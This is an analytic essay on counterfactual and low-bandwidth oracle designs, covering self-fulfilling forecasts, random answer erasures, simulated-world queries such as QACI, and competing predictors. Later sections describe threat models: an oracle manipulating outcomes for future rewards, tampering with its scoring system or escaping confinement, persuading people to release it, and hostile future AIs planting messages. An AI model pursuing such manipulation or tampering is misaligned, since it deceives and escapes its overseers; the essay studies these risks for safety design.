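*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) represents the counterfactual oracle as two worlds. People read the answer in the actual world but not in the second, and the reward depends only on the second. A simulated Earth could serve as that second world. Heitzig reports that some proposals for a "Scientist AI", a system that only makes predictions, similarly recommend asking only questions that assume the answer is deleted or has no effect.

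If the simulated analyst's screen is blank, there is no nesting and no equation f(p) = p to solve, so one 9-hour run is enough.

Designers could ensure that nobody reads the answer by erasing real answers at random and training the model on what happens afterward, by overwriting the answer inside the model, or by keeping only the simulated runs in which nobody happened to read it.

#### Erasing real answers

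Random erasures in the real world provide direct evidence of what happens when people get no answer. Since the random device has nothing to do with the company, the quarters with an erasure are otherwise like the rest, as in a randomized trial. Conditioning on the erasure therefore gives the same result as intervening to hide the answer. People who already have a simulated Earth could test it by checking whether its forecasts match the profits in a few quarters with real erasures.

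#### Overwriting the answer in the model

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposes an oracle whose answers are erased only inside its model. The oracle's only action is to display text on a screen. It chooses the text that best describes what happens in a model of the world where people always see a blank screen. It then displays that text to real people, so they never have to go without an answer.

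The model has to predict how people react to a blank screen. This is difficult if it learns from records and the real oracle always answers, because the records then contain no blank screens. Holtman suggests learning from occasions when people received the answer to a different question, which told them as little about the present one as a blank screen would. Developers could also blank the real screen occasionally to see what happens, which would bring back real erasures.

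A few blank screens in the records can be misleading. Suppose the real screen has gone blank only during three national power cuts, and the company earned 2 in each of those quarters. A model that had learned only that blank screens go with low profits would predict 2, when the correct answer is 6. A faithful simulated Earth would give 6, because its factories would still have power after the designers blanked the screen.

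Even in a faithful model, the designers have to find every copy of the answer, including any in the log files. If they miss one, they have to solve for p again.

A blank screen also has effects. For example, investors who were expecting a figure might get nervous, and the company then earns 5. Rubi and Johannes suggest replacing the oracle in the model with a simpler one whose predictions are fixed in advance. If the simulated screen always shows last quarter's profit of 8, the company in the model earns 4.2 + 0.6 × 8 = 9. If the real oracle then publishes 9, the real company earns 9.6. The forecast is 0.6 too low, compared with 1.8 for the forecast of 6. But the forecast now depends on the placeholder, rising by 0.6 for each extra unit on the simulated screen. Rubi and Johannes warn against letting the oracle influence the choice of replacement.

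#### Keeping the runs in which nobody read it

Suppose instead that the designers leave the model unchanged, simulate the quarter 10,000 times with different random details, and keep only the runs in which nobody reads the forecast. In 9,990 runs, the analyst reads it as usual. In eight runs, a fire destroys the company's laboratory, including the oracle's computer, and the company earns 1. In the other two, the analyst is ill, nobody else looks at the screen, and the company earns 6.

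The average profit in the ten runs without a reader is (8 × 1 + 2 × 6)/10 = 2. This correctly predicts what the company earns when nobody reads the forecast, but it mostly reflects the effects of fires, so it is of little use to a healthy analyst with an intact laboratory.

The more people value an oracle, the more unusual the circumstances would have to be for them to ignore it. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) raise this problem for language models in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. A language model conditions on its prompt, which means it infers what kind of world would contain that text. They worry that if the prompt says people are ignoring a powerful predictor, the model might infer that a deceptive AI has already taken over, and then predict what such an AI would write.

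More information can lead a model to more drastic inferences. In another of their examples, a model is given the fact that Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. With little other information about Hubinger, it might infer that the move was to be closer to family. If it also has the information that Hubinger grew up in the Bay Area, it would rule that out and might infer that there had been an earthquake.

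Hubinger and colleagues think it better to give the model a harmless reason for the answer to go unread. People commit in advance to ignoring the answer if a random number generator produces a certain number, and the designers then condition on that number. Suppose the number comes up 1% of the time. People then ignore the answer in about 100 of the 10,000 runs, and fires are as rare in those runs as in any others, so the average profit is very close to 6. The designers must select the runs by the generator's output. If they kept every run in which nobody read the forecast, they would also include the ten accidental cases, and the average would fall to about 5.6.

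The method works only if the model treats the number as random. Suppose it assigns a 1 in 10,000 chance to somebody having rigged the generator to force an erasure. If random erasures happen 1% of the time, rigging accounts for only about 1 erasure in 100. But if the designers make random erasures one in a million, so that people hardly ever lose an answer, rigging accounts for about 99 in 100, and the model's forecast is mainly about a world with a saboteur in it.

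Language models are especially vulnerable to this problem because, as Hubinger and colleagues stress, people can condition them only on observations. A saboteur could fake an observation, such as a report that the generator worked properly. People who can inspect a simulated Earth could check the generator itself and discard any run in which somebody had tampered with it.

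## Where the unread-answer question fails

### The reader has left the world described

In Heitzig's startup example, the company has a 0.4 chance of success if the oracle refuses to answer. If the oracle instead tells the founder and her investors 0.4, their reaction lowers the chance to about 0.31. The forecast was right for a startup whose backers had heard nothing, and telling them made it wrong.

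How much this matters depends on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. Reading a rainfall forecast doesn't change the rain. When people do react, the size of the first miss limits how far away the self-consistent answer can be. Let b be the unread forecast and f(b) the outcome if b is published. Suppose that changing the forecast changes the outcome by at most L times as much, with L below 1. The self-consistent answer is then at most |f(b) − b|/(1 − L) away from b. For the company, this limit is 1.8/0.4 = 4.5. If L were 0.05, a published forecast that missed by 0.1 would be within about 0.105 of the self-consistent one.

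Some questions have the same best answer even when the gap is large. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question *top answer preserving* if the answer that would score best when the oracle returns a blank also scores best when people read the oracle's answer. Asking which candidate will win an election qualifies if the favourite stays ahead after the oracle names them.

The gap also tends to be small when people want a piece of work instead of a forecast. Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes for good questions to ask an oracle. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the best suggestions for a counterfactual oracle used it to speed up difficult human work by asking what people would have produced. Suppose a team of mathematicians commits to spending a year on a problem if the random device erases the answer. The oracle then predicts the proof they would write, and if that proof is valid,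 it remains valid when someone reads it.

People ask for a warning in order to prevent what it predicts, so the unread answer should differ from what happens once they read it. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, study medical risk scores that help doctors decide whom to treat. They imagine a patient whose risk of a blood clot is 50% without treatment and 10% with it, and doctors who treat more heavily when the score is higher. A self-consistent score, one that stays accurate after doctors act on it, might be 30%. The doctors would respond with a mild treatment that lowered the risk to 30%, but the patient would get less treatment than a 50% risk calls for. If the doctors instead saw the unread answer of 50%, they would treat more heavily and the score would turn out to be false, which is what the patient wants.

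Heitzig's objection therefore matters most to readers who can only prepare for the outcome, such as an investor deciding whether to buy shares. That investor can privately correct the published 6 to 7.8, but only if the other investors don't do the same. If they all treat a published 6 as meaning 7.8, the company earns 8.88. They will notice this in the records and correct further, until everyone reads 6 as 10.5. The self-reference then returns in the readers' reasoning instead of the oracle's. In the bank example, depositors who correct for one another could in principle settle on any of the three self-consistent forecasts.

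Correction also needs records of similar cases. Heitzig notes that only the report the oracle makes is ever compared with an outcome. Past forecasts of 6 therefore don't show what would have followed a forecast of 9. There may be no records at all for a question that people ask only once.

### Other oracles and repeated questions

Armstrong and O'Rourke ban taking an erased question to a second oracle because two expected values differ. Let E₁ be the event that the random device erases the first oracle's answer, and E₂ the event that it erases the second's. The first oracle scores best by reporting E(F | E₁), the expected profit when nobody reads its answer. The analyst wants E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected profit when nobody reads either answer.

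Suppose the analyst ignores the ban and consults the second oracle whenever the first answer disappears. Each oracle loses 1% of its answers. The second oracle comes into use only after the first has gone silent, so an erasure of its answer leaves investors with nothing, and it reports 6. After 99% of the first oracle's erasures, investors therefore read a 6 and the company earns 7.8. After the other 1%, they read nothing and it earns 6. So

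E(F | E₁) = 0.99 × 7.8 + 0.01 × 6 ≈ 7.78, while E(F | E₁, E₂) = 6.

With a third oracle in reserve, the first would report about 8.86. Each backup adds roughly one round of the correction that leads to 10.5. Rubi and Johannes likewise conclude that n oracles, each predicting a world without itself, together carry out about n rounds of this correction.

Nobody has to break a rule for this to happen. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts a world in which its own forecast goes unread, but people in that world still read the other one. Apply this to the company, and suppose investors react to the average of whatever forecasts they can see. If both oracles report o, then

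o = 0.99 × (4.2 + 0.6o) + 0.01 × 6,

which gives o ≈ 10.39. Two oracles that each ignore their own influence end up almost exactly at the self-consistent answer. For the bank, the same calculation has three solutions, at about 0.10, 0.62 and 0.88, so the problem of choosing among several answers returns as well.

The labs could avoid this by sharing one random draw, so that both forecasts disappear together. E₁ and E₂ would then be the same event, and each oracle would report 6. They could also keep separate draws and score an oracle only when every forecast disappears. With 1% erasure rates, that would happen one time in 10,000 for two oracles and one in a million for three, so training would almost stop. In a simulated Earth, the designers would blank every oracle's screen, not just their own oracle's.

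Either arrangement is hard to enforce. A lab that broke the agreement while its rivals stayed silent would have the only forecast on the market. Others may run oracles in secret. It is also unclear which systems the agreement should cover. Rubi and Johannes point out that many existing systems make predictions, and that people can create self-fulfilling prophecies without any machine, as in asset bubbles. If a rule silenced every forecaster, the oracle would be predicting a very unfamiliar economy.

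An office with only one oracle can make the same mistake by rephrasing its question. Suppose the device erases the profit forecast, and the analyst then asks separately about revenue and costs. If the device erases neither answer, the analyst can subtract costs from revenue and publish the resulting profit forecast. Rubi and Johannes expect this to happen often, because people will want answers to all their questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke's design allows several questions to share one erasure, with a reward equal to the sum of the scores. If the office groups all its questions about the company this way, the device erases either all the answers or none. Somebody still has to recognise which questions are related, and that gets harder as the oracle's answers contain more information.

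### Silence is also news

People who expected an answer react when none comes, like the nervous investors who lowered the company's profit from 6 to 5. The investors' level of worry depends on why they think the screen is blank.

Suppose the device erases 1% of forecasts, and the office's managers hold back another 4%, always because the news is bad. An investor who sees no forecast should then think it 80% likely that the managers are hiding bad news. Investors sell, and profits suffer even in the quarters when the silence was random. The oracle learns only from those quarters, so its forecasts are too low for all the others. The office can prevent this particular mistake by immediately announcing that the random device caused the silence, but investors will still lack the figure they had planned around.

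sandfort, an entrant in Armstrong's contest, proposed hiding the erasure itself. The oracle chooses a message and a time to send it, and people receive the message at that time unless the device has erased it. They learn about an erasure only at the end of the period. They then record which message they wish they had received and when, and the oracle's penalty is the square of the difference in time, provided that it chose the right message. Before the chosen moment, people behave the same way whether or not an erasure has happened, because they can't tell.

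This suits alarms, where silence is normal, but works less well if people expect a message eventually. Say the device erases 1% of alerts, and the rest are equally likely to arrive on any of 100 days. After 50 silent days, the chance that the alert was erased is only about 2%. After 99 silent days it is about 50%, and people will start to act on that.

Erasing one answer also leaves all the earlier ones in place. A company that built a factory because of last year's forecast still has the factory. Doctors who have relied on a risk score for ten years may assess patients less accurately without it than doctors who never had one. The unread-answer question therefore can't show what the world would be like if nobody had ever built an oracle. This doesn't matter for most decisions, because the people who run the oracle can only choose whether to give or withhold today's answer.

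### What erasures cost

Medicine has a close counterpart to erasures. Pre-eclampsia is a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy, and aspirin lowers the risk. The ASPRE score estimates each patient's risk early in pregnancy and helps doctors decide who should take aspirin. Developers have to update the score as the population changes. If they train the new version on everyone's records, patients with high scores will look safer than they are, because many of them took aspirin.

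Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose withholding the score from a random *holdout set* of patients, who receive the usual care, and training the update on them. Using patients who received a score but no treatment isn't enough. Doctors usually have reasons for not treating someone, so those patients are unlikely to be typical.

The patients in the holdout set pay for this, because doctors allocate aspirin less accurately without the score. A small set makes the new score inaccurate for everybody else, and a large one leaves many patients without any score. The same trade-off applies to an oracle. Suppose an office will ask 10,000 similar questions, and that each erased answer costs one unit. Training on n erased answers leaves errors that cost 4/n units for every answer people read. The total cost is

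n + (10,000 − n) × 4/n.

| Answers erased | Cost of the erased answers | Cost of errors in the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 1,996 | 2,016 |
| 200 | 200 | 196 | 396 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 16 | 2,016 |

The best erasure rate here is 2%. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also assume that a model's squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but they let the true risks drift over time, so developers have to keep updating the model. They prove that the total loss for a population of N can then grow as slowly as N^(2/3). At that rate, a population 1,000 times larger would have 100 times the total loss, or a tenth as much per person. Any method that leaves a lasting bias in everybody's score has a total loss proportional to N, which is eventually larger. They conclude that withholding scores from some patients can be more ethical than the alternatives, although it looks doubtful at first.

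That argument depends on having many similar cases, but many of the questions people most want to ask an oracle are rare. Suppose the newspaper wants to check that 20% of banks like this one have a run when nobody reads a forecast. After 64 erasures, the standard error of the observed rate is √(0.2 × 0.8/64), or 5 percentage points. With a 1% erasure rate and 400 forecasts a quarter, collecting 64 erasures takes four years. Reducing the standard error to 1 point takes 1,600 erasures, or a hundred years. A 10% erasure rate would shorten the four years to about five months. The office would lose the same 64 answers in that time, but it would go on losing a tenth of its answers for as long as it kept that rate.

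Some answers are also too valuable to lose. If a warning about a failing dam would save 500 people, a 1% chance of erasing it means five deaths on average. The operators could exempt urgent questions from erasure, but then the oracle would never train on them, and a good record of predicting company profits is weak evidence that its predictions about dams are accurate. They could instead erase urgent answers once in 10,000 times and give each of those cases 100 times the weight in training. The average loss falls to 0.05 lives, but the oracle gets only one training example for every 10,000 emergencies.

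Locking the erased warning in a safe and opening it if things look bad doesn't help. People would then read the answer in exactly the cases where it could have the most effect, and the oracle's score would again depend on how they reacted. Blanking the screen only inside a simulated Earth avoids these losses, as long as the model correctly predicts what people do without an answer.

### Answers that the erasures never tested

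Some participants in online discussions doubt that training on unread answers is enough for a very capable predictor. Such a system could work out from first principles that self-fulfilling answers exist, even if its training included none. Another participant found the resulting scenarios far-fetched and thought AI agents were a more convincing concern.

The risk comes from the objective the predictor has learned, not from knowledge of self-fulfilling answers. An economist can know that a rumour would sink a bank and still not spread it. One predictor might have learned to report what a company would earn if nobody read the forecast, and another to make its forecast match whatever the company ends up earning. Records from before the oracle existed can't show which of these objectives a predictor has learned.

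Rubi and Johannes note that random erasures train a model to predict as though its answer will stay hidden, even when that seems unlikely. The second predictor doesn't know whether anyone will read its answer, but it can expect readers 99% of the time, so it minimises its expected squared error by announcing about 10.2. When an erasure happens, the company earns 6, the penalty is about 18, and training pushes the model towards 6. The objection is therefore much stronger against an oracle trained only on old data than against one whose answers are randomly erased.

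Erasures are poor at catching rare misbehaviour, though. Suppose a model gives a self-fulfilling answer to one question in 1,000, perhaps because those questions are unusual. With a 1% erasure rate, a bad answer becomes a training example about once in every 100,000 questions, which would take more than 60 years at 400 questions a quarter.

An oracle that cares about its future scores also poses a problem. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that it cares only about the current question. If a counterfactual oracle announces 7 instead of 6, it receives an extra penalty of 1 after an erasure, which is only 0.01 on average. If announcing 7 would lead people to ask easier questions next year, and this reduced later penalties by more than 0.01, an oracle with longer-term aims would do better to announce it. The lower the erasure rate, the smaller the future benefit needed to make manipulation worthwhile.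 Rubi and Johannes think it plausible that training produces oracles without such aims, but they know of no current method to guarantee or check this.

The design also assumes that the oracle can't tamper with the system that scores it. In the discussion of Dai's account, participants point out that one model might try to make its answer close to the true outcome, while another might try to make the scoring system display a low penalty. The two behave identically until the second finds a way to interfere with the system. Even the first might try to change the outcome to fit its answer if it escaped its confinement. The participants conclude that developers actually want a model that acts as if it had no influence on the outcome, even when it does, and they consider this an unnatural thing for training to produce.

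Rubi and Johannes would prefer an oracle that doesn't know that it exists or that anyone reads its answers. Developers would have to find and remove that knowledge from inside the model, or censor the training data so thoroughly that the model couldn't infer it. The model might be able to infer it just from learning that machines can make predictions.

### Messages from an AI in the unread future

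The last objection applies even to an oracle that has the aim its designers intended. Dai lists it among the dangers that the counterfactual design leaves open. Suppose that after an erasure, a hostile AI takes control of the source where the automatic system looks up the result, and puts its own text there. The system will score the oracle against that text. An oracle that foresees this gets the best score by giving the text as its answer on Wednesday, and people read the answer 99% of the time. If the text persuades them to build the hostile AI, or to build it sooner, an AI from a future that never happened has influenced the real future.

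Even an unlikely takeover can determine the oracle's answer. Suppose people ask for the single most probable text of a report that a research team would write after an erasure. A report can be written in so many ways that perhaps no ordinary version has a probability above one in a trillion. If a takeover has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, and the AI would always write the same message, that message is by far the most probable text. An oracle that instead picked a report at random, according to the probabilities, would give the message only once in 1,000 times. The trick is less likely to work when people ask for a single number, because ordinary outcomes are concentrated on a few values.

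The AI's motive for writing the message is less obvious, because the AI exists in the world where the device erased the answer, and only people in the other world read the message. Philosophers discuss this kind of choice in a puzzle called *counterfactual mugging*. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would hand over $100 on tails. The coin has landed on tails, and the predictor asks you for the $100. Someone who considers only the effects of paying now will refuse, while someone who follows whatever rule would have been best before the toss will pay.

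A hostile AI in the unread world is in the position of the person who sees tails. Armstrong suggests that AIs that only look forward would have no reason to send such messages. But people may not get to choose how a hostile AI reasons. Writing a few lines in a database would also take such an AI almost no effort, so even a slight inclination to help its counterpart could be enough to make it send a message.

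Oracles with overlapping forecasts could pass a message further back in time. Suppose a new oracle starts each day and predicts two days ahead. A hostile AI that will appear on Thursday can shape Wednesday's answer. If people read that answer and build the AI on Wednesday, it falls within the range of Tuesday's oracle, and so on back through the week. Armstrong first argued that such a chain could only hasten a hostile AI that was coming anyway. But two oracles with separate erasures might bring one about even if none was otherwise coming, if each gave an answer that led people to build an AI that would reward the other. Each oracle would have to treat its choice as linked to the other's, which ordinary training may not produce.

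Scoring an oracle only when all the overlapping oracles are silent would break the chain, because nobody in the world it predicts would then receive another oracle's message. Setting a date that no forecast crosses would also break the chain. Both approaches need coordination that rival labs might not manage.

Short horizons reduce the danger more directly. If the chance of a takeover is 1% a year, spread evenly, it is about 1 in 400 over three months and 1 in 5 million over the next ten minutes. In those ten minutes, the AI would have to appear and seize the source that the automatic system consults.

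Limiting the oracle to small answers also helps. A yes or no carries one bit. A profit between 0 and 50, rounded to one decimal place, has 501 possible values, or about nine bits. Neither can contain the design of an AI, though a single bit can still change an important decision. sandfort suggests getting longer answers by putting a series of small questions to separate counterfactual oracles and stopping at the first erasure. With ten questions and a 1% erasure rate, people would get the whole series about 90% of the time. But Armstrong and O'Rourke, discussing oracles with short lists of permitted answers, warn that two five-bit messages can each be safe while the ten-bit message they form is not.

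These limits rule out much of what made the unread-answer question attractive. Asking for a year of mathematicians' work requires a long answer and a long horizon, and this was one of the questions least affected by the difference between a world where nobody reads the answer and one where somebody does.

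## Simulated worlds and questions that the answer cannot affect

If the designers blank the oracle's screen in a simulation of present-day Earth, the simulation still contains investors, depositors and others who expect a forecast, so the designers still have to find every copy of the answer and predict how people react to silence. They could instead ask about a world the answer cannot reach, such as Earth as it was last week or an Earth that never contained an oracle.

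Suppose somebody asks which number a certain mathematician would have written down last Tuesday in reply to a certain problem. If the correct answer is c, it is still c whatever the oracle announces, and even if it stays silent. The reaction function is flat, with f(p) = c for every p, so the equation f(p) = p has exactly one solution, p = c, and a single run of the model finds it. Investors may buy shares because of the published answer, but last Tuesday's mathematician never hears about it, so nothing that readers do can make c false.

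### Replacing a question in the past

Tamsin Leake, of the AI safety group Orthogonal, proposed a design of this kind called *question-answer counterfactual intervals*, or QACI. A computer generates a large file of random digits and gives it to a user, who spends a day on it and then sends back a file containing an answer. The main part of the AI starts running only after that. The real file is noise, so the real answer doesn't matter. The AI has to work out what the user would have answered if the file had contained a question.

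The design replaces one file in the past with another of the same length. Everything else, including the user and the office, stays as it was that morning. This intervention is unusually gentle because a random file could just as easily have contained any other digits. Since the user's day ends before the AI starts, nothing the AI does can influence the reply.

Leake wanted to give an AI a goal. The user would write a mathematical rule for scoring the AI's possible actions, and the AI would look for an action with a high score. An oracle could use the same method to answer ordinary questions.

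The file is hard to find in a model that contains only particles or bits. In a formal version of the proposal, Leake and Persson search for suitable pairs of programs. One program, which we can call *split*, separates the state of the world into the file and everything else. The other, *join*, rebuilds a world from a file and everything else. Suppose the whole world is the eight bits 01101100, and the file is the four bits in the middle, 1011. Then

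split(01101100) = (1011, 0100)

join(0001, 0100) = 01000100.

The pair qualifies only if, for every possible new file, splitting the rebuilt world gives back that file and the same remainder. Here split(01000100) = (0001, 0100), as required. A *join* program that always rebuilt the old world would fail. Many pairs can pass this test, including some that scramble the rest of the world. Leake and Persson therefore give more weight to simple, fast programs, and to pairs whose altered worlds share more of their past with the real one.

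The altered world then runs forward, and a second search looks for the answer, which is identified by a signature. The signature is a long string of bits that takes a lot of computing to produce from the answer and the question. Leake and Persson provisionally make it 2^31 bits long, about 268 megabytes. The search favours matches that come soon after the question, because an AI built later in the simulated world could fill its surroundings with forged answers.

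#### Repeated calls

A day is too short for a hard question, so the simulated user can pass on notes. What one copy of the user writes becomes the question for another copy starting on the same morning, until one of them marks an answer as final. An answer can also be a formula that calls for further simulated days.

This lets self-reference back in. Suppose the user replies to question x with "the number I would give in reply to x, plus 1". The simulated user's reply is a definite piece of text, but it doesn't stand for any number. If the reply is "the number I would give in reply to x", every number fits. Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar problem in which a language model comes to believe it is predicting its own output, so whatever it writes is a correct prediction. Leake's users can avoid both kinds of reply by making sure that no chain of calls leads back to its starting point.

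Long chains are also fragile. If each simulated day has a 1% chance of going wrong, perhaps because a truck hits the user, a chain of 100 days has a 37% chance of succeeding. Leake suggests having several copies work in parallel, so that later ones can ignore a bad answer. With three copies at each step and a majority vote, the chain's chance of succeeding rises to about 97%, provided the failures are independent. Traffic accidents might be independent, but the copies are all the same person on the same morning, so they will share any blind spot that person has.

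### A civilization on an ancient Earth

*Counterfactual Civilization Simulation*, a thought experiment from an online forum, assumes a computer with no practical limits, complete knowledge of physics, and a perfect record of the world's present state.

Its organisers fill a marked-off area, the vessel, with AI safety researchers, laboratories, farms and enough people to start a population. They lay out a grid of chromium and zirconium tiles above it, in a pattern very unlikely to occur anywhere else. The computer finds the pattern in its model of the universe and copies the contents of the vessel. It then runs the model back two billion years, places the copy on the ancient Earth and runs the model forward.

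This world contains a colony with all the time it needs to work out how to make AI safe. It has no human history, no oracle and none of today's AI projects. When the colonists or their descendants have an answer, they put it in a second vessel and mark it with another agreed pattern. The computer detects the pattern, stops the simulation and reads the contents. The computer also stops the simulation if a century goes by without enough radio signals leaving the atmosphere, and reports that the colony has probably failed.

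The forum post chose two billion years ago as roughly the earliest time with enough oxygen. That is much too early, because the air then contained only a small fraction of today's oxygen and the colonists would suffocate. A few hundred million years ago would be better, and the rest of the plan would stay the same.

Unlike QACI, the plan needs only one call, and it gives the colonists centuries instead of a day. But somebody has to write down the laws of physics accurately enough for a simulated civilization to survive under them, whereas QACI leaves the AI to infer the physics from its data.

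#### Inhabitants who know they are simulated

The colonists know they are in a simulation and that people outside will read their message. The plan depends on this knowledge, since without it they would have no reason to send a message. A QACI user can also work out that they are simulated, because the real file was noise and only a simulated user opens a file that makes sense.

Our reaction can't alter what the colonists write, so there is still no equation to solve. But they can choose their words for the effect on us. They also have a reason never to write, because the simulation ends when they send their message. The forum post suggests that they might include scans of their brains so that they could join the people outside. If they try to predict our reaction by simulating our Earth, their model has to include our computer, which is simulating them, and the nesting starts again.

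Hubinger and colleagues raise a similar concern about language models. Suppose a company makes its decisions by having a model simulate an interview with a successful executive such as Bill Gates. The simulated Gates might realise from the questions that his answers are being used to run a company, and it isn't clear how he would react. A language model's characters might never notice such clues, though this could make the simulation less accurate. A faithful simulation can't prevent its inhabitants from noticing, so the designers have to rely on the inhabitants' goodwill.

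An isolated world does not stay free of AI either. According to the forum post, a friendly AI built by the colonists will probably write the final message. If the colonists build an unfriendly AI instead, or die out and another intelligent species evolves, someone else will write it.

### What isolation costs

In *Contest*, the 2019 announcement of the $1,000 prizes, Armstrong warns that a counterfactual oracle's answer may be "about another world, that we don't inhabit". That world differs from ours by one missing answer, while QACI's simulated world and the ancient Earth differ by much more.

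| Where the answer comes from | This quarter's profit | A problem in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Present-day Earth with a blank screen | 6, or 5 if silence worries investors | What people would prove if they got no answer |
| A past day with a new question | One person's estimate | What a chain of copies of that person would prove |
| An ancient Earth with a colony | Nothing, because the company never exists | What a whole civilization would prove |

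The profit column gets worse as the simulated world gets further from ours, while the mathematics column may well get better. A proof is valid in both worlds, and people here can check it. A recipe for a new material would also work here if the simulated physics is right. Advice on how to regulate AI companies is much more doubtful, because the colony might have no companies, and its laws would suit people who grew up knowing they were simulated.

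Distance causes a different problem for a predictor that learns from data instead of simulating Earth. Bengio and colleagues point out that a hypothetical question can depart from the real world but must be consistent with what the predictor has learned. The probability of A given B is the probability of both divided by the probability of B. If the data rule B out, this is 0/0, and no answer is better than any other. The data nearly rule out "Suppose that people lived on Earth two billion years ago." Designers with a simulated Earth avoid this problem because they place the colony there by hand and can run the model forward from any starting state, however improbable.

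Even a mild hypothetical can distort a learned predictor's output. When Hubinger and colleagues asked an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, whether newspaper excerpts were authentic, it often labeled those dated after 2022 inauthentic, even if it had labeled the same text authentic with an earlier date. They weakly believe that such models treat text about the future as fiction. Asking only about the present avoids this problem, but a model that predicts present-day researchers won't produce work that no present-day researcher could do.

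Simulating an earlier date can at least make it more likely that a human wrote the answer. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong chess game. If it dates from 1990, the players were most likely exceptional humans, but if it dates from 2022, a computer almost certainly played it. Someone who wants human work can therefore ask about a time before capable AI, but will get only what people could do then.

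### Insensitive questions about our own world

An investor who needs to know about this quarter can't use a world without the company. But some questions about our own world have answers that people's reactions don't change. The date of the next eclipse is an obvious example. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows how to turn some sensitive questions into insensitive ones by adding a condition. It calls an outcome Y, given a condition A, *forecast-invariant* if

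P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A),

where do(F) means intervening to publish the forecast F. In words, once A is settled, publishing a forecast makes no further difference to Y.

Suppose many people will catch Covid-19 unless officials order social distancing, and officials order it whenever the forecast probability of many infections is above one half. A forecast of 0.9 then leads to few infections and a forecast of 0.3 leads to many, so no single probability is right. But the oracle can give two probabilities, 1 without distancing and 0 with it, that are correct whatever the officials do.

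This works only if the condition captures all of the forecast's influence. If people also read the forecast and choose to stay at home, infections will fall even without an official order, and the first number will be wrong. That number also can't be checked if officials believe the forecast, because they will always order distancing and nobody will observe what happens without it. The designers of a simulated Earth could check it by running the simulation with and without the order.

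#### When the best answer stays the same

With the *top answer preserving* questions mentioned earlier, publishing an answer may change the outcome but not which answer is best. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's formal definition, L is the list of answers the oracle may give, including a blank answer ∅, and R(o′) is the reward for answer o′. A question qualifies if

argmax E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = argmax E(R(o′)),

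where argmax picks out the answer in L with the highest expected reward. On the left, every answer gets the score it would have earned in a world where the oracle returned a blank. On the right, each answer gets its score in the world where people read that answer.

For example, an oracle might be asked which of three shares, A, B or C, will rise most this week. If the oracle gives no answer, A will rise by 5%, B by 3% and C by 1%. The oracle gets a reward of 1 for naming the share that rises most, 0.5 for the second and 0 for the third.

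Suppose that naming a share attracts enough buyers to add one percentage point to its rise. If the oracle names A, A rises by 6% and comes first. If the oracle names B, B rises by 4% and still comes second. If the oracle names C, C still comes last. A is the best answer whether or not anyone reads the oracle's answer, so the question passes.

Now suppose that naming a share adds five points. B would rise by 8% if named, and C by 6%, and either would beat A's 5%. The oracle can make any of the three the winner by naming it, so all three answers earn the full reward and the question fails. The question passes as long as the oracle's influence is smaller than the two-point gap between A and B.

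To apply this test, people need to know how readers would react to every answer on the list. With a simulated Earth, they could find out by running the model once for each answer and once for the blank. For ten shares, that would take 11 runs of 9 hours each, or about four days. Without a simulated Earth, they have to judge whether the oracle's influence is small compared with the gap between the best answer and the second best.

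### A short list of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design is the *low-bandwidth oracle*. People always read its answer, and its reward depends on what happens afterwards, but it can choose only from L, a list of answers its designers consider safe. The designers might estimate the length of the shortest message that could persuade somebody to release the oracle, and allow only shorter ones. On Armstrong's invented curve, limiting the oracle to a list of 11 numbers kept it from finding the answer that would let it cheat.

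Because people see and act on the answer, this oracle can help with questions that are hard to settle afterwards. Suppose a foundation wants to know which research project to support. It funds the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, waits a year, and rewards the oracle according to how much better judges think its choice did. Their assessment can be entirely subjective, but they should probably not know which project the oracle chose, because its recommendation could influence them.

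The winning low-bandwidth suggestions in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest* were to predict crime and to criticise plans. A plan's flaws exist whether or not anyone points them out, so the oracle's criticism does not affect whether it is correct. Predicting crime needs more care, because police who read the forecast may go to the predicted location and change whether the crime happens.

A short list of permitted answers limits how much the oracle can influence events. If the list has N answers, the oracle can make an event at most N times as likely as a device that picks from the list at random would, because the largest of N probabilities can't exceed their sum. If a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance under random answers, a yes-or-no oracle can raise that to at most two in a million. With 1,024 permitted answers the limit is about one in a thousand, and a page of free text has so many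 possible answers that the limit rules nothing out. Choosing twenty yes-or-no answers together is equivalent to choosing from a list of about a million, which is one reason Armstrong and O'Rourke want the oracle to care only about the current question.

The limit gives little protection against events that are already fairly likely. When the newspaper's oracle could choose any number, it scored best by announcing that a run was certain, and restricting it to "run" and "no run" doesn't change that. If depositors treat these answers as forecasts of 1 and 0, "run" comes true slightly more often than "no run", so an oracle that earns a point for being right prints "run". The bank will then almost certainly have a run, even though the oracle has less than doubled the risk, since a coin toss between the two answers would have led to a run about 51% of the time.

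An entrant in the contest pointed out that even a short list of recommendations has the same weakness. If a hostile AI is about to appear and would reward the oracle once it took control, and one of the listed actions would stop the AI, the oracle scores best by recommending a different action.

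## Taking the choice among self-consistent answers away from the oracle

Depositors who read a forecast want to know how likely a bank run is now that everybody has read it. They can't learn this by asking about unread answers or isolated worlds, and the self-referential question has three correct answers, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Some researchers accept that a published answer will influence the world and try to keep the oracle from deciding how. Hudson makes predictors compete, Bengio and colleagues leave the decision to separate code that people can inspect, and Heitzig has the oracle report a set of probabilities that follows from a fixed rule.

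### Predictors that compete

An oracle that maximizes its own score announces that a bank run is certain, because a nearly certain outcome is easy to predict. Hudson proposes scoring each predictor on how much better it does than its rivals. A predictor then gains nothing by making the world more predictable, because its rivals' forecasts improve too.

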